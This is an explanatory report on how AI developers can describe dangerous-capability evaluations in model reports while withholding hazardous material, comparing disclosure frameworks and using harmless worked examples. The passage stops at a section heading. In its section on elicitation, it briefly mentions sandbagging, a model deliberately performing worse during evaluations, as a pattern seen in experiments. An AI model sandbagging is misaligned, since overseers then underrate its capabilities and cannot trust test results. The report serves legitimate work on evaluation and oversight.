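# Describing dangerous-capability evaluation methods without revealing hazardous content

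## Dangerous-capability evaluations and why reports about them leave things out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as mounting a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. AI developers run these tests on their most capable models before release, sometimes with outside specialists or government institutes. They then describe the tests in a model report, also called a "system card" or "model card", which they publish when they release the model. These descriptions are rarely complete. Publishing every question in a biological evaluation with its best answers would spread some of the knowledge that worried the testers. But if developers state only that the model passed, outsiders have nothing to check.

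*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out an early plan for such testing. It distinguished a model's capability to cause extreme harm from its inclination to do so, and dangerous-capability evaluations test only the capability. Under the pessimistic working assumption, developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its skills would be enough for someone to cause extreme harm by misusing it.

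### From a score to a release decision

In that plan, test results go into a risk assessment, which informs decisions on whether to continue training, whether and how to release the model, and how closely to guard it. Developers have since turned part of this into written if-then commitments. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that they usually set a capability threshold in some field. If tests place a model above it, the developer must apply stated safeguards, such as refusal training and content filters, to stop the model from giving harmful help. Crossing a low threshold may limit access to verified users, while crossing a high one may rule out public release, as Anthropic decided for its Mythos model on cybersecurity grounds.

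A high result does not always block a release. According to passages quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry, and released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before a model may move from research to internal use, and from there to the public.

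Deciding what to do based on a score takes a lot of judgement. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, teams of specialists used it to work on research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 in an earlier exercise with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model stayed below its second biology threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have changed it.

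### Three kinds of evaluation

Testers use three main methods, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has defined each of them for biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that testers usually run automatically, so that they can repeat the test and compare models. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes biology benchmarks such as ProtocolQA Open-Ended and TroubleshootingBench. However, Zhang notes that benchmarks capture little of the back-and-forth of real misuse.

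In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries. They follow up promising answers and try another approach when the model refuses, so they can find things that someone writing test questions in advance would not foresee. But the results depend heavily on the testers and their setup. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point to the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that the exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports on them rarely measure what the same motivated people could have done with an ordinary web search.

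An uplift study makes that comparison by running an experiment to measure how well people do a task with and without AI help. Participants are usually assigned at random to use either the model or only existing tools. The difference between the groups' results estimates how much the model adds. This is closer to what a regulator wants to know, though the result still depends on who took part, how long they had and which task they were given.

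The material a report has to protect depends on the evaluation method. It is mainly the questions and answer key for a benchmark, the transcripts of successful conversations for red-teaming, and the task and the participants' output for an uplift study.

### One benchmark from start to finish

A harmless example can illustrate the parts of an evaluation description as well as a dangerous one can. Suppose people feared counterfeit Parmesan, and a developer wanted to know whether its model could help amateurs make a convincing fake. The example and its figures are imaginary.

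The developer starts with a threat model, a statement of who might cause the harm, how, and what help they would need. In this example, the threat model describes a few amateurs with a home kitchen and a small budget, who can find recipes anywhere but cannot work out why a batch has gone wrong, so the evaluation tests troubleshooting. Two professional cheesemakers write questions that each briefly describe a failed cheese and ask for the cause and the remedy. Two colleagues check the answer key and remove disputed questions, leaving 50.

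The testers then set up the model. They choose a version without refusal training, since a refusal would hide what the model knows. They write instructions for it and add scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, use tools, keep notes or check its work. The model attempts each question four times, and the testers average the results. Counting only the best attempt could give a higher score for the same answers. An autograder, which is an AI model that marks another model's answers, compares every answer with the key, and a cheesemaker re-marks a tenth of them by hand.

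Thirty hobbyists with internet access take the same test and average 60%. This is the human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same or a comparable test. Before seeing any results, the developer wrote that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks the skill, and that anything higher would require more tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard proposed by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), uses the same cut-off in a sample text for a laboratory-troubleshooting test. The model scores 52%, so the developer makes an inability claim, which is a claim, based on the test, that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

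The claim is less certain than it looks. With 50 questions, the standard error of a 52% score can be as large as √(0.52 × 0.48 / 50), about 7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from roughly 38% to 66% (a 95% interval). The hobbyists' 60% is well inside that range. Reporting the number of questions lets readers calculate this and doesn't help a counterfeiter.

### Weak model or weak test

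Sampling error is easier to deal with than validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the capability it is meant to measure and its results apply to real conditions. Bengio and colleagues note that many benchmarks fall short on validity. Multiple-choice questions, for example, let models reach right answers by shortcuts, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low. McCaslin and colleagues mention answer keys so rigid that they reject a correct answer in different units, which makes a capable model look weak.

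Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a test. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its intermediate steps, could significantly raise its performance. Any test run before that discovery would have underrated the model. Safeguards left on can also lower a score, because a refusal counts as a failure. Bengio and colleagues add sandbagging, in which a model performs worse during an evaluation than in other contexts. Researchers have observed this pattern in experiments.

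Some made-up numbers illustrate how this affects an outsider's conclusion. Suppose the outsider initially thinks the model is as likely to have the skill as to lack it, and suppose a model without the skill would score low 95% of the time. If the testers elicited thoroughly, a model with the skill might score low only 10% of the time, so a low published score should leave the outsider about 90% confident that the skill is absent, since 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90. If the testers tried only one plain prompt, a model with the skill might score low 60% of the time, and the same published score would support only about 61% confidence.

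*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and holds that current tests cannot rule out a harmful capability. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, went further in February 2026, when he testified to the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe. That seems too strong for simple cases. If a model fails questions far easier than the real task, even after skilled people have tried hard to get good answers out of it, it probably cannot do the task. But readers can rely on this argument only if they know how hard those people tried. Some of the experts behind the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) want more openness about inability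 claims than about other findings, partly because outsiders need enough detail to review them.

### The hazards that Shevlane and colleagues listed

The 2023 paper, which had 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres, set out the reporting problem while such evaluations were still new. Its list of hazardous information begins with results, which might show that a harmful technology works and so attract investment to it. The paper cites a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. Test datasets are risky because another developer could use them to train a model in the skill being tested. Elicitation techniques might work on similar models, and the paper advises particular caution with those that took creativity, expert knowledge or long experimentation to find. The last item is any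 dangerous model that researchers have deliberately trained in order to study it.

Apart from any use to attackers, results that circulate before a release could tip off competitors, who might then rush out their own models and spend less time on safety. Tests that circulate too widely could end up in training data, and models would then pass them without being any safer. One proposal is therefore to hold some tests back.

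The brief advice on what to describe only in outline concerns reports from one developer to another. Under this advice, developers should report an important alignment problem promptly but give only a high-level overview of how they trained the model, unless a class of training methods is causing the problem. For dangerous capabilities, they should report that a model has passed a threshold and wait until release to share more. The threshold should be high enough to avoid revealing finer detail.

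This holds up better in some cases than in others. Developers now routinely announce that a model has crossed a threshold, and a statement that a model is "High" in biology probably teaches an attacker very little. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that a finding that confirms one specific new threat may be too sensitive to publish, even as a high-level statement. The 2023 paper asks developers to submit their risk assessments for outside comment, but it does not explain how anyone could check a result whose method appears only in outline. Later proposals, including the Forum's disclosure tiers and STREAM, try to fill that gap.

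### Four reasons for withholding detail

Reports leave out some details to prevent misuse, which is the reason most people think of first. Some of these details are operational content, which a person could act on to cause harm, such as a procedure, a target or a working technique. Publishing it creates an information hazard, the risk that spreading true information will help someone cause harm. The Forum also worries about attention hazards, where publication draws harmful actors towards a possibility they had overlooked.

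Publishing test questions and answers can contaminate future training data, even when the content is harmless. Models learn from text on the internet, so a later model may have trained on the answers, and the test then measures memory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's account of Bio-Probe, a test in which a model estimates whether an experiment will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The account describes the test without printing those results, which would spoil it.

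Developers also withhold information for commercial reasons. Bengio and colleagues accept that developers have legitimate reasons to say little about training data, including competition and intellectual property, but add that silence can also hide problems such as the use of unlicensed material. Developers may also want to avoid embarrassment. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) predicts that they will be reluctant to publish stress tests that point to inadequate safeguards. An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer is avoiding embarrassment or protecting a trade secret.

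Protecting the model's security is a separate reason to leave details out. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists exposing unfixed weaknesses and the systems that protect the model among the risks of detailed reports. The Forum would keep a specific vulnerability private until the developer has fixed it, or for a set period such as 12 months.

Each reason justifies leaving out different information for a different length of time, so a reader needs to know which one applies. A security reason should lapse once the flaw is fixed, so it is fair to ask for a date. A contamination reason lapses when the developer retires the test, and even before then an auditor can read the questions in confidence. The risk of misuse may justify withholding knowledge for as long as it stays dangerous, but often only part of a document needs to be withheld. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI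 Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests cutting sensitive passages that are not central to the results and sharing the remaining transcripts with evaluators. Commercial secrecy mainly protects the company, so the public has less reason to defer to it. In the Parmesan test, fear of counterfeiters could justify hiding the remedies, and fear of contamination could justify hiding the questions. Neither would justify leaving out the four attempts, the 30 hobbyists or the tenth of the answers that a cheesemaker re-marked.

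More than one reason can apply to the same omission. A private question bank can be dangerous, easy to spoil and expensive, in which case the developer should name all three reasons. Some omissions probably have no reason behind them. McCaslin and colleagues describe model reports as the work of several teams on aggressive commercial schedules, and find that they often omit basic facts about method. Even long reports can be unclear. Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model runs to 217 pages, but Mowshowitz, reviewing it in *Gemini 4 Argon*, often could not tell what the scores meant. If a developer had to give a reason for every omission, it would find that none of the four explains leaving out the number of graders.

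## Deciding which details are safe to publish

Before a developer can explain each omission, it has to decide which details of a test it can publish. For biological tests, it can use the Frontier Model Forum's tiers or STREAM, which was written by researchers outside the AI companies. Their guidance on results is mostly the same, but their guidance on methods differs.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

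In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum divided the information from a biological evaluation into three tiers. Anyone may read the public tier. The trusted tier goes to selected government agencies, researchers, vendors and other AI developers. The private tier stays with those responsible for the model's safeguards, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. The Forum marked eight of its eighteen items as dependent on the result, meaning they may move to another tier once the testers know how the model performed.

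| Tier | Not marked as dependent on the result | May move with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods of public benchmarks; results of public benchmarks; participant profile; study limitations | Models tested; task examples; analysis methodology; main high-level findings |
| Trusted | In-depth methods | Fully specified threat models; detailed analysis and interpretation of results; model enhancements |
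| Private | Training data; private datasets | Specific model vulnerabilities |

The public items let a reader follow the test in broad terms. "High-level methods" covers whether it was a benchmark, a red-teaming exercise or a controlled trial, and what kind of skill it tested. For a benchmark, the Forum also wants one example question, with the removal of hazardous words such as the name of a virus. The participant profile gives people's training in biology and experience with the model. The findings include the model's accuracy, the human score, and the risk level before and after safeguards. The account of the analysis should be detailed enough for readers to criticise the calculations.

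In the trusted tier, "in-depth methods" means the detailed research design and any datasets too hazardous or too commercially valuable to release. The Forum singles out uplift studies and would share their detailed methods only within trusted networks, or not at all. It also places model enhancements such as scaffolding in this tier, although many of its experts wanted them public. For the most severe threats, it would keep the full threat model mostly private.

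The private tier includes question banks and the data that improved a model's performance on a biology benchmark. A footnote allows developers to share the question banks with other evaluators in some cases.

Results can affect the sensitivity of more than the eight marked items. In other footnotes, the Forum allows testers to withhold the sub-domain, such as virology, or describe participants' backgrounds less precisely if the results make these details sensitive. Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer may publish little more than an overall risk level. A report could therefore give the least detail when its finding is most serious. Withholding details that would help an attacker is defensible, but the Forum cites no case in which a published evaluation helped anyone cause harm. Its tiers are based on expert discussions and the preliminary views of its member companies,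 which have their own reasons to prefer short reports.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

McCaslin and colleagues were more concerned that readers cannot tell how a developer ran a test. They published STREAM, which covers chemical and biological benchmarks, in August 2025. Three lead authors each drafted a version from a checklist that a team member had written earlier. They then merged the drafts and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

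| Group | Criteria | What a model report should state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The capability and threat in question, which scores would count as evidence, an example item |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of items, origin of the answer key, how the marking worked |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, efforts to bring out the best performance |
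| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, results under other test conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | The human score and who the people were, or why there is none and what replaces it |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

No ordinary benchmark has to meet all 28 criteria. Three of the grading criteria apply only to human graders and three only to autograders. Three of the baseline criteria apply only when there is a human baseline, and two only when there is none. A test with an autograder and a human baseline therefore has to meet 23.

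Most criteria have two levels: a report earns half a point for meeting the "minimum" and a whole point for meeting "full credit". For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of test runs. For the example item, the minimum is one question with a sample answer, and full credit also requires a statement of whether the question is typical. The criteria's developers wrote their own sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences. If so, lack of space is not a good reason for most omissions.

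The standard scores only how well a developer reports a test. A badly designed test could earn every point if the developer described it perfectly, because readers could then see its flaws. The information also has to appear in the model report itself, so a human baseline from the paper that introduced a benchmark earns nothing unless the developer repeats it there.

STREAM has four stated goals: to avoid sensitive or hazardous disclosure, prevent superficial compliance, spare safety teams unnecessary work and leave little room for subjective scoring. McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity specialists, outside evaluators and people who knew the companies' testing, and they changed or removed criteria that these reviewers flagged. A developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent party that provides an attestation. To check for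 subjectivity in the scoring, the team had five people score two recent model reports with a near-final version, and then clarified the wording.

### Where the two proposals conflict

Both groups would publish the scores, the human comparison, a redacted example and the limitations. But the Forum puts in-depth methods in the trusted tier whatever the result, while McCaslin and colleagues would publish much of the same material. They ask developers to describe the graders' instructions and how graders settled disagreements, give an example of the autograder's prompt (redacted if necessary) and state the limits on computing time. A developer that read the Forum's tiers literally could leave many of these details out of its public report.

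The Forum and STREAM differ even on the number of questions. The Forum asks benchmark studies to report whether the test was a single question or a series, whereas STREAM requires the actual number.

STREAM and the Forum also differ on threat models and interpretation. STREAM requires developers to state the type of attacker, the type of misuse and the AI capability that would enable it. One sample text describes a small group of attackers who have about $15,000 and no education beyond an undergraduate science degree. The Forum does not define a "fully specified" threat model, so a developer could argue that this text belongs in either tier. STREAM also requires a forecast of how the model might improve over the next three to six months. The Forum might well treat a detailed forecast as interpretation for trusted readers only.

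The Forum's reasons for its tiers resolve some of this conflict. It wants to protect hazardous datasets, proprietary benchmarks and, in some cases, experimental techniques. The rule for settling graders' disagreements is a detail of method, but it is none of these. A developer that gave more weight to the reasons behind the tiers than to their labels could meet most of STREAM's grading criteria without going against the Forum.

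The Forum and STREAM disagree more deeply about what to do when nobody is sure whether a detail is safe to publish. The Forum would share information more widely only with high confidence that this creates no information or attention hazard. STREAM requires developers to publish a detail unless they believe it is hazardous, proprietary or otherwise inappropriate to share. Suppose a team invents a new way to check an autograder's marks and has not worked out whether an attacker could use it. By default, the team would keep the method in the trusted tier under the Forum's approach but include it in the report under STREAM.

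The case for the Forum's caution is that a developer cannot take back what it has published, and one mistake in biology could do great harm. But withholding information also has drawbacks, since McCaslin and colleagues argue that governments need this evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. The Forum's default seems right for the content of hazardous questions, where a mistake could hand someone a working method. It makes much less sense for numbers that describe an evaluation procedure, so "methods" is too broad a category for a single default.

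### Canadian guidance and ordinary testing practice

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in 2026 by ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the Canadian AI Safety Institute, recommends as much transparency as possible by default. At a minimum, evaluators should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits on interpretation, and any conflicts of interest. They may withhold hazardous datasets, findings about bypassing safeguards, and questions that could contaminate training data.

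ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results with little risk of misuse. Trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations may see more sensitive material under controls. The system's developer or owner may need the detailed findings to fix the weaknesses they describe. These audiences resemble the Forum's tiers, except that ISED separates them mainly by what they need the information for.

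For a dangerous dataset, ISED advises describing how the evaluators created and checked it and adding metadata, such as its size and subjects. Invented examples can illustrate the questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* gives an idea of how much such a description can convey. It covers DualChem, a recent chemistry benchmark that Scale AI developed with the US government's AI standards centre. The benchmark has 600 questions from several areas of chemistry. Experts curated them, PhD-level evaluators reviewed them, and Scale withheld the data so that models could not learn the answers. The best models scored roughly 67%.

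If that score covers all 600 questions, a reader can work out a 95% interval of about 63% to 71% without seeing any of them. The reader still cannot tell whether the correct answers include those to the most worrying questions. Expert review offers some reassurance that the questions make sense, but it cannot replace reading them.

Withholding only a few questions may not prevent contamination. ISED notes that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones and train on those, so evaluators may have to withhold a large share of the test. Even a harmless benchmark may therefore need a description that readers can understand without seeing the questions.

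Guidance on ordinary evaluations is a useful minimum because it covers what testers should record even when nothing is dangerous. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a draft, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to define objectives, choose benchmarks, run the tests, and analyse and report the results.

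The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, later built on this draft. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample. If they adjust the prompts or scoring rules, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

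The US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has also produced a template for evaluation reports. ISED expects more evaluators to use such templates, provided that they stay flexible enough to cover the purpose, method, model settings and uncertainty of very different tests. Much of this information is as easy to report for a biological test as for a customer-service test. If a developer withholds a detail about the biological test that it would report for the customer-service test, it should be able to explain why publishing that detail is dangerous.

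This guidance doesn't yet cover red-teaming or uplift studies, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left out of its document. In November 2026 the US centre asked for comments on a separate draft about uplift, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, which is now also in the centre's name.

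### Four questions to ask about a detail

Together, these documents suggest four questions that a developer can ask about any single detail.

One way to judge whether a detail is safe to publish is to ask whether someone could act on it. In the imaginary test on forging Parmesan, a forger could use the remedies but not the number of questions. Categories are harder to judge. "Troubleshooting" only names a skill, but a list of the twelve faults that most often defeat beginners would tell a forger what to study.

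Whether a detail is widely known seems a better test than whether it exists somewhere on the internet. The Forum would publish the methods and results of public benchmarks in full, since secrecy would gain little. But a public fact can still be hard to find. If a safety report cites a remark from an obscure thesis as a sign of danger, it directs attackers to that remark, which is an attention hazard. McCaslin and colleagues include detailed information about specific pathogens that is not widely known in their list of hazards.

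**Does it become hazardous in combination with other details?** ISED recommends carefully analysing what people could infer from the published information. Suppose the Parmesan report states that the model did best on one unnamed stage of cheesemaking, which had nine questions. If an appendix lists the number of questions for each stage, and only ageing had nine, readers can identify the stage, though neither detail reveals it alone. The second detail could also be in an earlier report or a contractor's paper, so someone needs to read all of these together before publication.

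**Does the hazard depend on the result?** A task category may be harmless if the model failed and sensitive if it did well. The Forum's marked items allow for this, but readers can learn something about the result from an omission. Suppose a developer names the sub-domain in 95% of reports with low scores and 20% of those with high scores, and a reader initially considers both results equally likely. If a report omits it, the chance that the score was high rises to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05), or about 94%.

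A developer can avoid this leak by choosing a rule before the test and following it whatever the result. For example, it could leave the sub-domain out of every report, though readers would then lose harmless information too. The leak matters less when the developer announces that the model has crossed a threshold, and more for finer details, such as which skill pushed the model over.

### One test at four levels of abstraction

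From here on, this report uses one fictional test to show what readers lose as a description becomes more general. A developer wants to know how well its model can troubleshoot a harmless laboratory protocol, the classroom method of using filter paper to separate the pigments in spinach leaves. The model attempts each of the test's 100 open-ended tasks once and scores 30%. Before the test, the developer set the level of concern at 50% because experts had scored 50% on the same tasks.

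**Full task text.** At the lowest level of abstraction, the developer publishes all 100 tasks with the answer key. One of them might read:

> A student puts a spot of spinach extract on a strip of filter paper and stands the strip in a jar of solvent. After ten minutes the solvent is green and the paper is almost blank. What went wrong, and what should the student change?
>
> Answer: The spot was below the surface of the solvent, so the pigment washed off into the jar. The student should use less solvent or place the spot higher.

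A reader with the full set can check the answer key for mistakes, judge whether the tasks resemble real laboratory problems and run the test on another model. In a dangerous field, the same material would include fixes that an attacker could use. Even for a harmless subject like spinach, publication might make the test less reliable for later models.

**Structured description.** Here the developer removes the tasks and keeps the facts about them:

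> The test has 100 open-ended tasks on finding faults in a classroom method for separating plant pigments. Laboratory teachers wrote the tasks, and other teachers checked the answer key. The model attempted each task once, and graders marked each answer right or wrong. The model scored 30%. Before the test, we set our level of concern at 50%, the experts' average score on the same tasks.

The developer can add one invented task and state how typical it is. From this description, a reader can work out a 95% interval of about 21% to 39% for the model, well below the level of concern. The reader can also see that the model had only one try at each task, so its score might rise with more tries. But outsiders cannot check the answer key or rerun the test, and they have to trust the developer's word that the invented task is as hard as the real ones.

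The hardest choice at this level is whether to publish score breakdowns. Suppose 20 of the 100 tasks are about choosing a solvent, and the model solves 18 of them but only 12 of the other 80. Its average is 30%, but it solves 90% of the solvent tasks. A reader who sees only the average would badly underestimate the model on that skill. But if the report on the dangerous version of this test named the category, an attacker could learn exactly what to ask the model about.

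As a compromise, the developer could report that the model solved 90% of the tasks in one unnamed category and tell an independent body which category it was. The public would then know that the average is misleading. The developer would still have to check that no other published detail, such as the size of the category, identifies it.

**Summary.** The next version fits into a sentence:

> On an open-ended test of laboratory troubleshooting, the model scored 30%, below the experts' 50%.

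This leaves out the number of tasks. If there were only ten, the same approximation would give an interval of about 2% to 58%, and the model could easily be as good as the experts. The reader also doesn't know whether the 30% came from one attempt or the best of several, who checked the key, or when the developer chose the level of concern. If the developer chose 50% after seeing the score, the comparison is much weaker evidence.

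Hiding these facts adds very little safety. Even in a dangerous version of the test, an attacker could not act on knowing that there were 100 tasks or that the model had one attempt at each. A high score would not make either detail dangerous, and it is hard to think of another published detail that would. Replacing the full tasks with a structured description already removes almost all the material that someone could misuse, so reducing that description to a summary mainly takes evidence away from honest readers.

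**Bare conclusion.** At the highest level of abstraction, only the verdict remains:

> Our testing found that the model does not reach our level of concern for laboratory troubleshooting.

If a developer reports only that a model scored below the limit, it can publish the same sentence for a model that scores 30% and a later one that scores 48%, and readers get no warning that the models are approaching the limit. Readers also don't know that the limit was the experts' score, so they can't argue that it should have been lower and can only decide whether to trust the developer.

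Publishing only the conclusion may be justified when the result itself is hazardous. That reason doesn't apply to the fictional test, because the model stayed below the level of concern.

A developer can choose a different level of detail for each part of a report. If the tasks are dangerous, it can describe them only by category and still publish in full the number of tasks, the attempts, the marking and the experts' score.

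## Describing the tasks

Readers who cannot see a test's tasks have to judge its validity from other facts about the test. For almost any test, a developer can safely publish the capability it measures, an outline of the actor and harm, the category of task, the number of tasks, the answer format, the difficulty and whether the test is public.

### Capability, actor and harm

A score is hard to interpret until the reader knows whose attack the model might be helping. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic divided its biological tests between two threat models, one for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to obtain a weapon and one for state programmes with moderate resources. A question that any trained virologist could answer is relevant to the first threat, because an amateur lacks that knowledge, but hardly relevant to the second, because a state programme can employ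 virologists. Readers who know which actor a test concerns can spot when it is too easy or too hard for its purpose.

Readers also need to know how closely the tasks resemble the dangerous activity being evaluated. Anthropic used "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms as a weak proxy for developing new weapons. It expected that a model that did badly on them would be unable to help develop such weapons, but it did not know what score should count as a pass. With that explanation, readers know to give a low score more weight than a high one.

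McCaslin and colleagues want developers to point out major gaps of this kind. In one of their sample texts, a fictional developer admits that about 30% of the questions cover laboratory techniques that most attackers would probably never use. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark for AI agents, states that it tests individual design steps rather than finished designs. These statements stop readers from inferring too much from a score and would not help an attacker.

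### Task category

Most tasks fall into four broad categories: recall, troubleshooting, planning and multi-step agent work. In the spinach example, the sample task about the almost blank paper tests troubleshooting, while a recall task might be to name the pigment that travels furthest up the paper. A planning task might be to work out how to run the experiment with half the usual equipment. In an agent task, the model might have to use software tools to control a camera, measure the coloured bands and write up the results.

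A task's category affects how worrying a high score is. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reviewed the biological tests of eight developers after the release of Claude Opus 4. Many questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a public multiple-choice test, seemed to the reviewers like science-quiz questions. They found the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed it around faults in virology experiments, and the answers often depend on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. A report could truthfully describe both tests as "biology questions", but a high score on the VCT is more worrying.

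Even "troubleshooting" can cover quite different tasks. ProtocolQA, another public benchmark, tests whether models can find artificial errors inserted into published laboratory protocols. Epoch AI points out that a real attacker could look up the correct protocol. If a report on a private test included one sentence on where the errors came from, readers could see whether the same objection applies.

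For agent tasks, readers also need to know how many steps a task has and what counts as finishing it. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes a test in which four models tried to break into ten practice computers. None fully succeeded, but on average they completed 41% to 54% of the intermediate steps. When a model failed a step, the testers gave it the correct result and let it continue. The percentages therefore measure how well the models handled separate steps, but readers who didn't know about the help might think the models got halfway through an attack alone.

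### Number of tasks and choice of subset

The number of tasks lets readers estimate sampling error, as in the Parmesan example. If the developer used only part of a longer test, McCaslin and colleagues also ask for the number of tasks in the full test and the reason for the selection. Choosing unusually hard tasks lowers the score, while dropping irrelevant ones can make the test a better measure of the threat.

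The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes its selection briefly, stating that the developers used all 107 text-only questions from the July 2026 release of the VCT. Readers can see that the score does not cover questions with images. The version that Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 included such questions, so readers should not compare the two scores directly. Beam also came first on a 100-question test about human pathogens, but only one percentage point, or one question, separated the top five models. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence that Beam has more knowledge than the others.

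A large number of tasks does not guarantee broad coverage. *DRYLAB-Bench* has 30 tasks, but the spread in the models' raw risk scores was 6.8 times as large on one task as on any other. The ranking based on that task alone had a correlation of 0.87 with the ranking based on the raw total for all 30. *DRYLAB-Bench* therefore puts each task on a common scale for its main results and reports the raw total only for comparison.

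Variants of the same task can also inflate the count. Meta built a private hacking test from 12 templates, each based on a different technique. It could generate several challenges from each template but reported results out of 12. If it had counted ten variants of each template as 120 tasks, the test would have looked ten times as large without covering more techniques.

### How the answer format can change a conclusion

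A model that guesses at random on a multiple-choice question with five options and one correct answer will be right 20% of the time. If the model instead has to judge each of five statements true or false, and gets credit only when all five judgments are right, random guessing succeeds about 3% of the time (1 in 32), even if the subject and wording of the statements are identical.

In 2025, a difference in format affected what readers could conclude about two OpenAI models. OpenAI's report on o3, published that April, used a version of the VCT in which the model had to pick one answer. SecureBio later tested o3 and its predecessor o1 in the format it recommends, in which the model has to find every correct answer. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, set the results side by side:

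| Answer format | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick one answer | 59% | 59% |
| Find all correct answers | 35% | 44% |

In the first row, o3 looks no better than o1 at troubleshooting virology experiments, but the second row shows a gain of nine percentage points. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format may have reached their ceiling, so it could no longer distinguish the models. That is plausible, but 59% would be a low ceiling. The version in OpenAI's report also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for the whole difference.

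The format also matters when comparing models with people. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% when they had to find all the correct answers, and both models outperformed them in the same format. But comparing the experts' 22.1% with the models' 59%, which came from an easier version, would greatly exaggerate the gap.

OpenAI stated which format it used, and it could not have reported a departure from SecureBio's recommendation, which was published only afterwards. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI clearly explained that it had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Open-ended questions are not always harder, though. Epoch AI notes that the VCT was harder for models when they had to select all the correct statements than when they wrote their own answers. The developer should therefore name the exact format, rather than just calling the questions "challenging" or "open-ended". Doing so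 seems unlikely to help an attacker.

### Difficulty and public access

Developers often label tasks as easy, medium or hard, but the labels may describe difficulty for people rather than for models. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, bases its labels on how quickly people solved each challenge in competition. Meta found that its older Llama 4 Maverick model solved none of the medium challenges but one of the eight hard ones (12.5%). The difference is only one challenge, and Meta adds that some hard challenges may suit a model better than some medium ones.

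A more useful description would explain where the labels came from and give earlier models' scores on the same tasks. If a model from two years ago already solved most of them, a high score for the new one is not evidence of a recent jump in capability. A redacted sample task can also show how difficult the tasks are, but Reed and colleagues found no sample questions in the three model reports they examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

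Whether a test is public affects how well readers can check it and how long it stays useful. Epoch AI found that readers could interpret results on publicly described benchmarks because they could usually see example questions. But models had quickly matched or passed experts' scores on most of these tests. A low score was good evidence that a model added little risk, but a high score was ambiguous. Private tests may avoid some contamination, but Epoch AI found that developers described most of them in too little detail for anyone to know what they measured.

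A model may be able to answer the questions in a private test without reasoning through them. Anthropic noticed that some of the computational biology tasks it used for Claude Opus 4 let models score very highly by searching the scientific literature or remembering it from training. The tasks were meant to measure original analysis, so scores achieved this way did not reflect that ability. A developer should report such a flaw even if it cannot publicly identify the affected tasks.

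### A private test with 33 questions

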